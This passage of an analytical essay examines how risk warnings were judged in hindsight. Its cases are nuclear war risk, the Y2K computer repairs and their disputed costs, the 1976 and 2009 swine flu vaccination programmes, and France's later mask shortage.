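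The campaigners look less prescient about how the danger would return. Blair mainly feared that a false alarm would start a war nobody wanted, but the fear over Ukraine has been that Russia would deliberately use a nuclear weapon to avoid losing. Taking long-range missiles off alert would have done little to prevent that. In more than four years of fighting next to NATO's borders, no known false alarm has brought either side close to a launch, which is slight evidence that Blair's fear was exaggerated.

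Abolition has so far failed as a political project. The treaty that the campaigners helped to bring about lasted 15 years, and nothing has replaced it. Critics can also point to Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory and was then invaded, making other governments less likely to do the same. But the campaigners were right that the risk would persist, and their failure to persuade governments does not make that warning less accurate.

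### What the absence of nuclear war shows

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Mueller thinks nuclear war, like nuclear terrorism, was never likely. "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated," he writes. He quotes several failed predictions, including one from 1960 in which the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would explode within ten years. Mueller argues that the great powers had learned from two world wars not to start a third, and that the Soviet Union never seriously planned to attack the West. If he is right, neither the weapons nor the campaigners can have prevented much.

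Defenders of deterrence credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace. Winston Churchill predicted in 1955 that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror". On this view, leaders who would once have risked a war held back because they knew that nobody could win it, and abolitionists were trying to remove what restrained them. Donald Rumsfeld, who like McNamara served as US defense secretary, said that the West had won the Cold War through resolve and courage, not luck. In *Luck in war*, Hatfield quotes this alongside McNamara's verdict on the Cuban missile crisis, "we lucked out". Butler thought the world had escaped nuclear war by "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", and suspected that the last had mattered most.

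The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has tried to make luck a serious subject of study. In an interview with Columbia University (2022), he argues that factors beyond anyone's control prevented a nuclear explosion in several important cases, yet people infer from the absence of unwanted explosions that governments had complete control of the weapons. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, also challenges the assumption that fear of nuclear war automatically makes leaders careful. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Fidel Castro urged the Soviet leader to consider a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded Cuba, though he knew that the island would probably be destroyed.

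The record since 1945 can rule out some estimates of the risk but not others. For the 77 years since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, the chance of no nuclear war depends on the yearly risk as follows:

- at 5 per cent a year, about 2 per cent;
- at 1 per cent a year, about 46 per cent;
- at 0.1 per cent a year, about 93 per cent.

Mueller is therefore right that the long peace is strong evidence against Snow's kind of certainty. But it favours an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent by only about 2 to 1. The difference matters a great deal, because at 1 per cent a year a child born now would have a better than even chance of seeing a nuclear war within 80 years. Mueller's choice between extraordinary luck and overstated risks leaves out the 1 per cent case, in which the world had a roughly even chance of avoiding nuclear war until now.

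Since the peace can't settle the matter, the two sides argue about near misses and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Believers in deterrence can say that in 1983 a frightened Soviet leadership would have waited for radar confirmation even if Petrov had reported an attack. Pelopidas would reply that nobody can know this, and that treating it as certain is the overconfidence he warns about. Pelopidas has the stronger argument, but it shows only that control was incomplete, not how often luck was needed. A system with several checks can survive the failure of one without much luck.

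Mueller and advocates such as Blair disagree less about policy than about history. Mueller says that a healthy appreciation of the dangers led governments to adopt safer practices, which gives some credit to the people who kept drawing attention to those dangers. He also recommends cutting the arsenals and "stepping back from dangerous strategies and postures", as Blair did for most of his career.

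## The year 2000 computer problem

In the late 1990s, an engineer could find out what a computer would do on 1 January 2000 by setting its clock forward, whereas nobody can rerun the Cold War to see whether it would have ended in a nuclear war. Thousands of these clock tests gave better evidence about the baseline risk of the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, than anyone has had about nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. Even so, people still disagree about whether the repairs were worth the money, and most Americans now think they were a waste.

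### The fault

Many programs stored a year as two digits and assumed it was in the twentieth century. To find the age of someone born in 1965, such a program subtracted 65 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 it correctly got 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000 it would get 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35, and might then print nonsense, reject the record or stop. Sorting and comparing dates went wrong for the same reason, so a credit card that expired in 2000 looked as if it had expired in 1900.

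The habit of storing years as two digits dated from punched cards, which had room for only 80 characters, and it lasted because computer storage was expensive. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written programs this way in the 1960s and 1970s and had been proud of the space he saved. He said it never entered his mind that anyone would still be using the programs decades later.

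The fault was most common in old business software that ran payrolls, pensions, insurance and bank accounts. It also affected the clocks in some personal computers. Engineers feared it was widespread in embedded systems, the chips that control equipment such as lifts, production lines and hospital machines. Some programmers made a separate mistake about leap years. They knew a year ending in 00 is not normally a leap year but forgot the exception for years divisible by 400, so their programs had no 29 February 2000.

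Programmers could repair the software in two main ways. They could expand every year to four digits, which meant changing every program and file that shared the data. Or they could keep two digits and add a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. The rule was cheaper but only postponed the problem. Both methods were laborious because a bank might have 50,000 programs, many of which used one another's results.

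### Who raised the alarm

The programmer Bob Bemer warned about two-digit years long before most companies took an interest. According to Time, he met "nothing but derision" before he retired in 1982. Peter de Jager, a Canadian, noticed the problem in the late 1970s as a young computer operator at IBM. His manager told him to relax because somebody would fix it in the 22 years that remained. In 1993 the trade magazine Computerworld published de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000". It made him the best-known person to warn of the problem, and he worked on nothing else until 2000.

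De Jager's warnings were conditional forecasts. In *You've got to be Kidding!* (de Jager, January 1997), he wrote that "unless they are fixed" all computer programs would stop working, and asked readers to imagine a world without air traffic or traffic lights. This condition was much clearer than Graham Allison's "on the current path", and organisations later met it by fixing most of their important systems. The forecast was still exaggerated, because many programs did not use the date.

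Officials made vaguer predictions. Senator Robert Bennett of Utah chaired a special committee on the problem, whose members included Richard Lugar. In June 1998 Bennett said he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, a range that covered almost any outcome. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* reprinted his statement. Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions* reported that his committee concluded in March 1999 that talk of the death of civilisation was greatly exaggerated but that the problem was "very real".

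At the extreme, some writers predicted "the end of the world as we know it", a phrase so common that people shortened it to TEOTWAWKI. The Christian fundamentalist Gary North ran a large website about the collapse he expected. A Vanity Fair article described computers giving "idiot answers" and "lunatic commands", and Cleveland Scene summarised the expected result as power, water and banking failing, followed by riots. North's religious views made him easy to dismiss, but LA Weekly pointed out that he was neither the only believer in a collapse nor a typical one.

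### What the repairs cost

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of Bennett's Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, contains most of the commonly cited figures. These include estimates by the market research firms Gartner and International Data Corporation (IDC).

| Spending by | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
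| US government and business | About $100 billion | US Commerce Department |
| United States | $134 billion | IDC |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
| World | $320 billion | IDC |
| World | $500 billion | A Newsweek journalist |

Organisations had no agreed method for estimating the cost of year 2000 repairs, and many allowed a dollar for each line of code. The totals also include new equipment that companies would have bought a few years later anyway, so they overstate what the fault cost. Some of the spending had nothing to do with the fault. The software engineer Martyn Thomas recalls in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that some suppliers forced customers to upgrade by refusing to certify equipment they knew contained no clock.

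### What the tests found

Thomas led international Y2K services at the consulting firm Deloitte, so he had a professional interest in the problem, but his examples are specific. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks in one of its car plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out. The next year a Swedish utility set the computers of a nuclear reactor to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry found that a fault in the firing equipment for its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have left them useless. About a tenth of Visa card readers could not accept cards that expired after 1999.

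These tests established what would have happened to particular machines without repair, but a test of one machine can't show what would have happened to a country. A reader of *Y2K*, a forum post that likens the repair effort to AI alignment, thought that being able to check the counterfactual so easily must have been decisive. The Swedish reactor's shutdown is good evidence that the fault was real. It is also good evidence that designers had prepared for faults, since a reactor should shut down when its computers fail.

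Complete counts are more useful than engineers' recollections, because engineers naturally remember their most alarming discoveries. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its machinery. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault. Any of these faults could still have stopped a production line, because Kraft would not sell food unless it was sure it had cooked it properly.

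The worst fears about embedded chips proved wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail, but the Senate committee reported that tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent. Based on the New York Review of Books's figure of about 50 billion chips worldwide, that was a drop from at least a billion failures to about 500,000. The collapse scenarios depended heavily on these chips, because nobody could have found and replaced them all in time.

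Ordinary software had far more faults, though not all of them mattered. Before 2000 a British consultancy tested 4,000 popular packages for personal computers and found that 64.2 per cent could produce "non-compliant results". According to Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb*, these packages included some that would not run after 1999 and others that made "the odd mistake".

### What went wrong

Computers began to make mistakes as soon as they had to handle dates after 1999. In the late 1980s the stock system at the British retailer Marks & Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat that was due to expire in 2000, because it read the date as 1900. In the last week of December 1999, thousands of British shops had trouble taking cards because their machines checked dates four working days ahead and did not recognise the year 2000.

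The electricity supply kept working on 1 January 2000. The Senate committee listed hundreds of failures in dozens of countries, most of them trivial or soon corrected. About $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health programme for older people, arrived a day late. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. The Pentagon could not process intelligence from some satellites for two and a half hours, which Thomas blames on a botched repair.

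Thomas's list also includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The committee mentioned only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven American plants and a few problems at plants abroad. Its lower count is more credible. Although it could not verify every report it received, it was trying to show that the threat had been real, and it would hardly have left out 15 shutdowns if it had known of them.

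The most serious harm on Thomas's list involved nine British hospitals, whose computer system began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. Because age affects the risk of Down's syndrome, more than 150 women received wrong results. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusually high number of babies were being born with the condition.

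### The countries and firms that did little

The Australian economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that the repairs prevented some minor problems but that most of the money was wasted. His main evidence is that countries and small firms that did little also had little trouble, which makes them a rough comparison group for those that did a lot.

Italy's official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999. That November a semi-official British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments announced plans to withdraw non-essential staff from some of their embassies. But Italy had no serious disruption, and neither did the many American small businesses that surveys had found unprepared.

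Quiggin recommended repairing the few systems that had to work continuously and leaving the rest until something broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure". He made this case in an Australian newspaper in September 1999, before the outcome was known.

He also drew on a Gartner estimate that 35 per cent of all failures would happen during 1999, as companies began using dates in the next financial year. If so, there should have been about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. No critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, so the best estimate for 2000 was that none would. This was a good reason to stop spending in late 1999, but it is weak evidence about the baseline risk in 1996, because large organisations had already repaired most of their important systems by 1999. The possible saving was also limited. IDC estimated that American spending in 1999 was $34 billion, about a quarter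 of the country's total for the whole effort.

Defenders of the repairs reply that those who spent little benefited from other people's work. A supplier that corrected its software did so for every customer, in Milan as well as Chicago. Programmers also developed tools that found and fixed the dates automatically. Thomas writes that the cost of repairing old business software fell from $1–2 a line in 1996 to a few cents, which let late starters catch up.

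The committee's list supports this reply, because several of the failures hit organisations that had not installed an available update. Shops that had ignored a free upgrade to their payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts. In Kazakhstan, lift and air-conditioning controls in government buildings failed for the same reason. The updates presumably prevented similar trouble for everyone who installed them, but a small firm could survive most such trouble.

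Quiggin answers that if Italy could rely on other countries' repairs, Australia should have done the same instead of spending an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to pay for the tools. He adds that relying on others' repairs doesn't fit the official advice that every organisation had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He is right about the devices, which needed little attention anyway, but a supplier that had sold the same software to thousands of firms could easily fix it for all of them at once. Italy's quiet new year is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

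The White House council on the problem suggested in its final report that the countries that did little about it depended less on computers. This explains why very poor countries had little trouble, but Quiggin calls the explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were ubiquitous. He adds that countries with older machines should have suffered more, since the fault was most common in old software.

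Spending figures also weaken the comparison. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations set up in 1999, divided each country's spending that year by its number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for its number of computers. Spending came to about $195 a line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Italy therefore spent a substantial amount, about half the American rate. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, because Italy did much of its work in 1999 and the Americans had started years earlier.

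Another explanation is that small firms had failures but repaired them quickly and told nobody. The White House council's report also made this point, in a passage that Quiggin quotes. Surveys before 2000 had found that more than 70 per cent of companies had already had Y2K faults, and the public had heard about almost none of them. According to Deseret News, Bennett said much the same of foreign countries, where people were "simply embarrassed" about their problems. A national blackout would have been too visible to hide, so embarrassment can only explain silence about smaller faults, such as a wrong invoice. This explanation is probably correct, but it does not justify the spending, because Quiggin had recommended repairing things after they broke.

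But his policy works only if people notice the failure, and as the British hospitals illustrate, a wrong test result looks much like a right one. Some failures also have to be fixed quickly. A programmer who had worked on laboratory software replied to a later post on Quiggin's blog that if all the machines in a large pathology laboratory had failed at once, samples would have spoiled and urgent tests would have piled up.

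Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair, and by his account Italy repaired some of its critical systems and left most other things alone. Italy's experience is therefore good evidence for his policy and against the collapse scenarios, but it doesn't show that banks and governments could safely have done nothing. The English-speaking countries probably spent too much, especially on checking equipment and small offices. Nobody knows how much of the spending was unnecessary, because neither the American government nor the Australian government, whose official account of its programme was 17 pages long, compared the costs with the benefits afterwards.

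Quiggin attributes the excess to how organisations assign blame. A manager who argued for waiting would gain little if nothing broke, but could lose a job or face a lawsuit if something did. Repairing everything carried almost no risk for a manager, because the repairs would seem to have worked if nothing broke.

### What the public thought

At first, most Americans credited the repairs. On 28 December 1999, 59 per cent called the warnings necessary precautions and 38 per cent called them overreactions, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*. When CBS asked on 2 January 2000 why there had been so few problems, 63 per cent chose the time and effort spent on repairs and 32 per cent thought the problems had never been serious, according to CBS News' *Poll*.

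By January 2024 opinion had reversed. In a YouGov poll of Americans aged 30 and over, 68 per cent called Y2K an exaggerated problem that had wasted time and resources, and 14 per cent called it a serious problem that had been managed effectively.

The two polls are not strictly comparable. Some of the people YouGov questioned had been small children in 1999, and they could not answer that the problem was exaggerated but still worth fixing. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole change. People polled in the first days of 2000 had spent two years hearing about the repairs, but 24 years later many remembered only that nothing had happened. The preparedness paradox seems to have taken hold gradually. Among people who remembered being worried at the time, 25 per cent credited good management, compared with 9 per cent of others, but even most of the worried group thought the problem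 had been exaggerated.

### How the engineers, officials and prophets were judged

Some newspaper columnists were less generous than the public in January 2000. Wood (2000) mocked the "terrifying forecasts" of nuclear meltdowns, falling planes and martial law. In New Zealand, Rankin (2000) reported in *Rankin On Thursday* that some people were already calling the scare a conspiracy by computer consultants, although Rankin thought the benefits of the work had exceeded its costs.

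De Jager took much of the abuse. He told IT World Canada that people like him were "being crucified" and that he had received death threats on his home telephone. His wife asked him to remove the "Y2K" licence plate from their car. He conceded that he might have worried too much about other countries, possibly because they had done work nobody else knew about. Later he said that strangers called him part of a hoax and that this had affected his business, though people in the computer industry still knew what he had done. He said of the industry's work, "We did brilliantly".

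Peter de Jager stopped predicting disaster before 2000 arrived. In 1998 he wrote that the problem was effectively solved, according to a summary on Slashdot's *Peter de Jager*. Twenty years after the event, he told Columbia Engineering that the Toronto Star had wanted to photograph him with his survival supplies in 1999, but lost interest when he offered an ordinary Canadian kitchen cupboard. He spent New Year's Eve on a flight from Chicago to London to show that he thought flying was safe. "I didn't fix a single line of code," he said in the same interview. He had only tried to persuade people to test their systems. His contribution was therefore indirect and is hard to separate from that of the auditors and regulators who later made companies act. But his 1993 article came years before most governments did anything, so he has a better claim than most to have started the work early.

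The engineers who did the repairs received neither abuse nor much recognition. The work was spread over so many people and programs that no single repair stood out. The computer scientist Peter Neumann told an interviewer for SRI International that many critical systems would have failed without the repairs. Zachary Loeb, a historian whose dissertation covers the repairs, has tried to make them better known. In a passage quoted in Omnia's *How the End of the World Came and Went*, Loeb wrote that most people who remember Y2K remember it as "something of a joke".

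Officials did better. In its final report, the Senate committee praised five of them by name, including Greenspan, for reassuring investors, and John Koskinen, who had run the White House council. The committee was hardly independent, since it was also praising its own work. But YouGov found that although most Americans thought the effort had been wasteful, more approved than disapproved of how the government and companies had handled the problem, so voters had apparently forgiven officials for being too careful.

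The people who predicted social collapse were the only group whose forecasts plainly failed, and a few of their followers claimed that society really had collapsed and that someone was hiding it. These forecasters had little standing with officials to lose. Before 2000 they had been useful to supporters of a large repair programme, who could present themselves as the sensible centre between North and sceptics like Quiggin. Afterwards the association probably hurt people such as de Jager, because critics remembered their warnings and the forecasts of collapse as the same prediction.

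### Later reassessments

Phillimore and Davison (2002) note in *A precautionary tale* that there was little discussion of whether the spending was justified. The usual answer was that it had been worth it "just to be on the safe side". They describe the repairs as an unexpected use of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a possible danger before they are certain how great it is. It was unexpected because the companies and governments that paid for the repairs routinely opposed such caution over environmental problems like global warming. The principle supports the decision to act, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. Quiggin replies that a precaution need not reduce the risk to zero, and that watchfulness would have been enough for most systems.

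Some people have cited Y2K as a reason not to heed experts at all. In *An echo of Y2K*, Quiggin (2009) complains that climate sceptics mostly went along with the alarm before 2000, then began citing it as a false alarm within weeks of the new year. Thomas disagrees with Quiggin about the repairs but also rejects this use of the episode, calling Y2K a near miss.

The people who had predicted a quiet new year gained little from being right. Australia's Treasury had said beforehand that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, but The Canberra Times later reported that the clamour had drowned out this warning. Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind, and that sceptics like him had received "vindication, but no credit".

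## The swine flu vaccination programmes of 1976 and 2009

Critics of the Y2K repairs mostly complained about wasted money, but the vaccine used in the American swine flu programme of 1976 injured and killed some of the people who took it, and the epidemic never came. In 2009 a swine flu pandemic did come, but it was milder than officials had feared. In both cases, the people who had prepared for something worse took the blame.

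### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 recruits crowded into Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, after the Christmas break, and many soon fell ill. Most of those with influenza had that winter's ordinary strain, but some had a virus that the state laboratory could not identify. One soldier with the unknown virus refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. In February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta identified the virus as swine flu.

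Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. The sick soldiers had not been near pigs, so they must have caught it from each other.

In *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006) counted 13 patients, including the one who died, and estimated from blood tests that about 230 recruits had caught the virus. The last known patient entered hospital on 9 February, and the virus disappeared from the camp that month. Nobody isolated it from a patient outside the fort. According to *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza*, each infected soldier passed the virus to an average of 1.2 others. An outbreak dies out if that number stays below one, as it probably would have among people who weren't sharing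 barracks.

### How a small chance became a national programme

The best account of the decisions is *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician. They interviewed most of the people involved about what they had known at each stage.

| 1976 | Decision | What was known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Advisers to the CDC recommend making a vaccine and planning its use | 13 cases, perhaps 500 infections, no spread beyond Fort Dix |
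| 24 March | President Gerald Ford announces vaccination for everyone | No new cases, probability of a pandemic "unknown" |
| 12 August | Ford signs a law making the government liable for injuries | No new outbreak, insurers unwilling to cover the manufacturers |
| 1 October | Vaccination begins | Still no new outbreak, and the flu season about to start |
| 16 December | The government suspends vaccination | Over 40 million people vaccinated, cases of paralysis, almost no swine flu |

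Most of the advisers who met on 10 March privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent. The exception was Edwin Kilbourne, an eminent influenza specialist, who thought a pandemic very likely. He had just written in The New York Times that pandemics came every 11 years, citing those in 1946, 1957 and 1968. None of the advisers mentioned their odds at the meeting, because they thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a personal judgement.

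David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and proposed vaccinating 213 million people in three months. Two days later David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". The evidence had not changed since the advisers met, but Mathews treated a pandemic as certain and assumed it would be as deadly as the one in 1918. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* confirms that nobody at the advisers' meeting had equated the virus with the 1918 virus.

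Ford's staff were suspicious of Sencer but felt trapped. If the president refused and the memorandum leaked, he would seem to have risked lives to save money. One aide called it "a gun to our head". On 24 March, Ford asked a group of scientists at the White House for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to meet privately with anyone who had doubts. One scientist later regretted not telling him to wait until there was a real threat.

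Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, had asked on 10 March what evidence would lead the committee to store the vaccine instead of using it. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million people. The committee never answered his question. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile because the vaccine took two weeks to work, while air travellers could spread flu across the country in days.

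### The vaccinations and the paralysis

The manufacturers' insurers refused to cover claims over the vaccine, and Congress was slow to pass a liability law. Then an unexplained illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Laboratories ruled out influenza within days, but the scare helped get the law passed.

Soon after vaccination began, three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. A CDC official explained only after the suspensions that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day, so some would inevitably die just after an injection. Investigators found no link between the deaths and the vaccine, and Ford was vaccinated on television to reassure the public.

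A real problem emerged in November, when a Minnesota doctor reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. The state's vaccination officer called the CDC, which showed no interest in a single case. The officer then searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of the syndrome after flu vaccination. More cases soon appeared in Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey.

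Between October 1976 and late January 1977, doctors reported 1,098 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome nationwide, including 532 in people who had recently received the swine flu vaccine, according to *Neurological Manifestations of Influenza Vaccination*. A 2003 scientific review put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, according to the CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines*. For 40 million people, that is about 400 extra cases. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million, which implies about 20 deaths.

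These risks would have been small compared with those of a pandemic, but no pandemic occurred. The government suspended the programme while it investigated, and mass vaccination never resumed.

### The dismissal of David Sencer

Sencer's staff had expected to be blamed whatever happened. One recalled thinking in March that if a pandemic came, people would be angry about not getting their shots in time, and if none came, the agency would be accused of "crying wolf".

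In January 1977 Jimmy Carter's new health secretary, Joseph Califano, decided to replace Sencer after consulting outsiders. The news leaked on 7 February, during a public meeting about whether to release some of the stored vaccine, and Califano took Sencer aside to talk in view of the press. That evening he told reporters that Sencer had been director for ten years and that institutions needed to be "rejuvenated and revitalized". Neustadt and Fineberg confirm that Califano replaced Sencer partly because of his long tenure, but also because swine flu had made him less effective. Reporters and CDC staff saw the dismissal as a punishment for the programme.

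Neustadt and Fineberg found that people in Washington, medicine and journalism overwhelmingly remembered the 1976 programme as a "fiasco", a "disaster" or a "tragedy". The two feared that for some years the CDC would find it harder to win support for preventive medicine. Sencer's reputation recovered among his colleagues, and the agency's museum now bears his name.

### Whether the decision was a good one

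Sencer's defenders can't claim that he prevented an epidemic, because the virus had disappeared from Fort Dix more than seven months before the first public vaccinations and would have disappeared even if Ford had done nothing. The preparedness paradox therefore doesn't apply. His defenders have to argue instead that he made a good decision with the evidence he had. Condemning him only because the pandemic never came would be outcome bias.

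By that test, making the vaccine was sensible. The 1957 pandemic killed roughly 70,000 Americans, so a 2 per cent chance of another like it meant 1,400 expected deaths. A vaccine that prevented only some of those deaths would have been worth the $135 million Ford requested. The decision was also urgent, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters needed to fertilise the eggs.

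The decision to inject everyone was not urgent, and Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is that Sencer combined it with the decision to make the vaccine. He could have made the vaccine, prepared the states to use it, and specified in advance what would start the injections, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Some sceptical state officials said afterwards that they could have planned and completed their vaccinations within two months if swine flu had returned.

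In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Donald Millar, who had run the programme under him, defend the decision to vaccinate at once. They point out that the first American outbreak of 1918 came in spring, months before the widespread outbreaks of late summer, so a quiet spring in 1976 was little reassurance. They feared that a new outbreak would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations. Kilbourne offers a similar defence in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, where he writes that his "unyielding position" against stockpiling was based on the science available.

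Sencer was right that waiting carried a risk, because two months might well have been too long in a fast pandemic. But injecting tens of millions of healthy people also carried a risk, and Alexander had raised it in March, before anyone knew about the paralysis. Sencer did not give Ford the information to compare the two risks. He and Millar concede that the decision is "worthy of serious question and debate", though they conclude that the government was wise to put protecting the public first. The case for making the vaccine and waiting for a second outbreak is stronger, and it doesn't depend on hindsight.

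Neustadt and Fineberg had some reason to be hard on Sencer, since Califano had both dismissed him and commissioned their study. But they also criticise Mathews, Ford's staff and the scientists, and they credit the programme with vaccinating twice as many people as any earlier flu campaign. The monitoring Sencer set up also helped reveal the side effect that ended the programme.

### The charge that the WHO faked a pandemic

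In April 2009 a different swine flu virus appeared in North America. It spread around the world, and on 11 June the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. Governments ordered vaccine for much of their populations, but most patients recovered quickly. By January 2010 Britain, France and Germany were cutting their orders, partly because one dose had turned out to be enough, according to CIDRAP's *Health officials, experts reject 'false pandemic' charges*.

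Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, thought the alarm was a commercial fraud. He chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's assembly, whose members come from the parliaments of 47 countries. In December 2009 he and 13 other members introduced a motion, *Faked Pandemics* (Wodarg, Aburto Baselga and colleagues, 2009), which accused drug companies of influencing scientists and official agencies to alarm governments. At a hearing in January 2010, Keiji Fukuda of the WHO replied that the pandemic was "a scientifically well-documented event", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Under scrutiny WHO pharma attempt to explain “dangerous nonsense” of pandemic* (2010).

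The assembly's rapporteur, the British politician Paul Flynn, had signed Wodarg's motion, so its inquiry was not neutral. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), a resolution adopted that June, said that the WHO had "vastly overestimated" the danger and that governments had wasted large sums. It went less far than Wodarg on corruption, expressing concern about the industry's "possible influence" without establishing that there had been any. Its best-founded complaint was that the WHO had refused to name the members of the emergency committee that advised it on the pandemic, or to publish their financial interests.

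Two other critics, Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story, saw no conspiracy but blamed the WHO for sticking rigidly to plans it had made before the outbreak. They also said that the WHO had dropped severity from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared. Many people took "pandemic" to mean a deadly disease, while the WHO was using it for one that had spread widely.

The WHO asked an outside committee to review its response, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 programme three decades earlier. The committee heard witnesses in public and could see internal documents. It found "no evidence of malfeasance", as Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response* reported, but it did find shortcomings and criticised the secrecy about who sat on the emergency committee. In the preface to the final report, published in WHO's *Implementation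 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), Fineberg wrote that "we were lucky this time" and that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

The review is good evidence against Wodarg's charge of fraud. It does not settle whether governments bought too much vaccine, because the committee did not examine the cost-effectiveness of the response or how individual countries performed.

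The death toll was also higher than it first seemed. By February 2010 the WHO had counted about 16,000 laboratory-confirmed deaths. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* calls such counts the "tip of the iceberg", because estimates for earlier pandemics also included unconfirmed deaths. A later estimate, cited in *Trumping the Centers for Disease Control*, was 284,000. That is close to the toll of a mild ordinary flu season, but more of the dead were under 60. The assembly was therefore right that the pandemic was much less severe than officials had feared, but it was real. Wodarg's motion had also warned of unknown side effects, and researchers later linked one of the vaccines, Pandemrix, to narcolepsy in children and teenagers.

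*COVID-19*, a later critique of the WHO's leadership, suggests that these accusations made the organisation more cautious about declaring emergencies. This is plausible, but the paper qualifies the claim with "apparently", and the WHO had other reasons to hesitate in later outbreaks, including pressure from the affected countries.

### Roselyne Bachelot and the French masks

Roselyne Bachelot, the French health minister, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine in 2009. Experts then expected each person to need two doses, so the order would have covered nearly three-quarters of the population. Fewer than six million people were vaccinated. In January 2010, after it became clear that one dose was enough, the government cancelled 50 million doses.

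Comedians and opposition politicians ridiculed Bachelot for panicking and for enriching drug companies, and both houses of parliament held inquiries. Some of the criticism would have been fair even if the pandemic had been severe. The contracts made it hard to reduce the order, and the government had set up vaccination centres in gymnasiums instead of relying on family doctors, whom many patients trusted more. France recorded just over 300 confirmed deaths, but vaccination did little to keep the number low, because so few people were vaccinated, many of them late in the epidemic.

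Her time in office ended less abruptly than Sencer's. She left the health ministry in a reshuffle in November 2010 but stayed in the cabinet as minister for social affairs until 2012. She then left politics and became a television and radio presenter.

When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, France did not have enough masks for its doctors and nurses. Around 2010 the state held about a billion surgical masks and at least 600 million FFP2 masks, which fit tightly and filter the air the wearer breathes in. By early 2020 it had about 117 million surgical masks for adults and no FFP2 masks. Old recordings of Bachelot defending her precautions spread online, and many people who had laughed at her said she had been right. In July 2020 she returned to government as culture minister.

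Many commentators drew a direct line from the mockery to the shortage, arguing that no later minister wanted to be accused of the same extravagance. The sequence of decisions gives this only partial support:

- In 2011 the government's public health advisers recommended keeping FFP2 masks for health workers at high risk, which reduced the number the state thought it needed.
- In 2013 the government made employers, including hospitals, responsible for supplying masks to their own staff. Many did not build up stocks, and the state did not check.
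- In 2018 tests showed that most of the remaining surgical masks no longer met the required standard. Officials had most of them destroyed and ordered far fewer replacements, although experts had advised that a pandemic could require a billion.

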